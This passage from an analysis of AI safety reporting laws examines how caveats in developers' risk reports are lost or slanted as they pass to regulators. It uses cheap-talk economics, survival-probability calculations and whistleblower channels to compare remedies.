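| Personal stake | None or very little | Fines, sales, careers and blame |

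Jagiello and Hills's volunteers worked in writing, and their messages still lost content quickly. The task seems to matter more than whether the message is written, since strong language models kept nearly all the facts in Zeng's briefs when asked to pass on everything. Written reports mean that nobody on an official route has to rely on memory, but this will help only if people copy the important caveats word for word.

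The official route's shorter length is a clearer advantage. At the rate of loss seen later in the triclosan chains, a third of the content would survive five links, about three times as much as would survive ten. Runaway amplification is also unlikely in so few steps because it starts slowly. But a short chain can still do great damage, as the one at NASA did.

The Columbia case makes it less clear that experts relay reports better than volunteers do. People later in the official route also lack expertise in AI. Staff at an emergency agency write California's annual report, and a legislator's aide may cover AI along with housing and water. They will find it hard to tell an essential caveat from a routine one.

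Access to the original should correct many factual errors, although rereading the documents did not remove the slant in Jagiello and Hills's chains. Access would also let officials write each update from the full record, which worked better in Liu's games than writing from the last update. The EU's AI Office is in a good position to do both. Californian officials can read the published documents, but they have no specific right to see the material behind them.

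Having someone approve a summary before it is sent has a mixed record. Scientists' approval of press releases did not prevent exaggeration, and when Ham restated McCormack's briefing without its caveats, McCormack agreed. Company lawyers may add caveats instead of removing them, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a lawyer's caveat such as "results may vary" protects the company and still leaves out the fact that all six bad runs used the same kind of prompt. The evaluator is the person most likely to notice what is missing, but SB 53 does not give the evaluator a right to see the summary before it goes out.

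### What the writers have at stake

Unlike the laboratory volunteers, a developer has reason to make a risk sound smaller, because it might lose sales or face new restrictions if its message worries people. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a founding paper in the economics of biased advice.

Suppose a risk's level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The developer knows the level but the official does not. The official wants restrictions that match the risk, and the developer wants them 10 points lower. The developer can claim any level without penalty, and nobody can check the claim.

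The official can't trust exact numbers here. If the official believed them, a developer with a risk of 60 would report 50. An official who expected this would add 10, so the developer would subtract more, and so on. Crawford and Sobel show that only vague messages can be credible. In this example, the developer can convey at most whether the risk is "low" (below 70) or "high" (above 70).

The official sets restrictions equal to the average risk in the range each message covers, which is 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". A developer with a risk of exactly 70 wants restrictions of 60, which is 25 points from both, so it has no preference between the messages. A developer with a lower risk prefers to say "low", and one with a higher risk prefers to say "high", so the official can believe both messages.

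The number of useful messages depends on how far the two sides' interests differ. If *b* is the gap between them as a fraction of the scale, it is the largest whole number *N* for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

| Gap between their preferred restrictions | Most messages the official can believe |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1 (nothing useful) |

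This differs from drift because the official knows about the developer's bias and allows for it. The restrictions are therefore right on average, although the official loses detail. In practice, officials may misjudge the bias, and then they will be misled as well.

The reporting laws make false claims more costly than Crawford and Sobel assume. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation against large developers but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. New York's fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. These fines are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but a public finding that it misled a regulator might cost it much more.

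The result also changes when officials can check the claims. Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that if a seller can prove how good a product is and cannot lie about it, buyers should take silence as a bad sign. The seller then has a reason to disclose even mediocre results. An official could treat an unexplained redaction the same way, but only after noticing it. A reader of an aggregated annual report cannot tell which details are missing.

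However, developers don't always want to play down a risk. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to report an incident but not for reporting too many, so a cautious company might report trivial incidents too and leave officials to pick out the serious ones. Officials also have interests, since they may be blamed for ignoring a true warning or for disrupting an industry over a false one. At NASA the pressure was against raising an alarm, while before the Iraq war some analysts felt pressure not to question one. To predict how the interests of people in a chain will change a warning, we would need to know which mistake they fear more.

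### When an intermediary helps

Adding people between the developer and the official seems to make matters worse. *Hierarchical Cheap Talk* (2013), by Attila Ambrus, Eduardo Azevedo and Yuichiro Kamada, extends this kind of analysis to a chain of people who all want to influence the final decision. If nobody in the chain acts at random, the intermediaries can block information but can't improve on direct communication, and their order makes no difference. Order did matter in the mathematical chains with different priors, where a stubborn person had the most influence near the end.

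In *Mediation, Arbitration and Negotiation* (2009), Maria Goltsman, Johannes Hörner and colleagues worked out the best that a neutral intermediary could do, and found that it sometimes involves deliberately adding randomness to the message. The official then reacts less strongly to bad news, so the developer has less to lose by admitting it.

If the developer wants restrictions 30 points lower than the official does, it can't credibly tell the official anything directly, and the official's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 28.9 points. The best possible neutral intermediary reduces that to 26.5. If the developer wants restrictions 10 points lower, the intermediary reduces the error only from 17.6 to 17.3. Maxim Ivanov showed in *Communication via a Strategic Mediator* (2010) that an intermediary with a suitable bias can do as well as the neutral one.

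Regulators are unlikely to blur reports at random, and the gain would hardly justify it. The anonymised annual reports may have a similar benefit if developers admit more when legislators can't single them out. But the agency receiving each report still knows who sent it, so the effect could be small.

An intermediary who gathers new evidence can help much more than one who only passes on a report. In the economic models described here, intermediaries know only what they hear, but an auditor can rerun a test and the EU's AI Office can examine a model.

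### What opening the original is worth

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much source access could matter. Suppose that a caveat has a 0.8 chance of surviving each link, and so a 0.41 chance of surviving four. Now suppose that half of the final readers open the original and that all of these find the caveat. The share who learn of it is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.70

These inputs are all assumptions. The 0.8 is borrowed from people talking about triclosan, and nobody has measured how often officials open the documents behind a briefing. But the result is useful for comparing remedies. If no one opened the original but each writer halved the loss, giving the caveat a 0.9 chance of surviving each link, 66% of readers would learn of it. Slightly more would learn of it if the chance stayed at 0.8 but half the readers opened the original.

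The calculation also assumes that readers are equally likely to open the original whether or not their summary includes the caveat, but seeing the caveat may make them curious. If everyone who had already seen it opened the original, only 9% of readers would learn of the caveat there, and the total would be 50% instead of 70%. If only readers who had not seen it opened the original, the total would be 91%. A link to the full report will therefore help most if the summary tells readers what they will find there, for example "see page 12 for the conditions under which this happened".

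Finding the caveat also takes effort. If only 60% of the people who open a long document notice the caveat, the share who learn of it falls from 70% to 59%. Redactions could reduce that share further.

### Several routes at once

Officials can also hear about a risk from more than one source. SB 53 protects employees who warn the Attorney General or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must let employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share the concerns every quarter with all directors except those the employee accuses.

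But this protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Other employees still have California's general whistleblower protections. New York's final act leaves out whistleblower protections and outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

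A second channel is most useful when its bias differs from that of the first. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan modelled a decision-maker who consults two fully informed experts, one after the other. In their model, consulting both always helps if the experts are biased in opposite directions and never helps if they are biased in the same direction. An official who has heard from a developer may therefore learn more from a worried employee or a sceptical evaluator than from another company that wants to avoid the same regulation.

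The channels also need to separate early. Suppose that a caveat travels by three routes of four links each, again with a 0.8 chance of surviving each link:

| Links the three routes share | Chance that at least one version keeps the caveat |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| The first | 71% |
| The first three | 51% |
| All four | 41% |

If three officials each have their staff summarise the same published document, their routes separate only at the last link. An outside reviewer who works from the developer's unredacted report starts much earlier in the chain, and one who can see the test logs starts earlier still.
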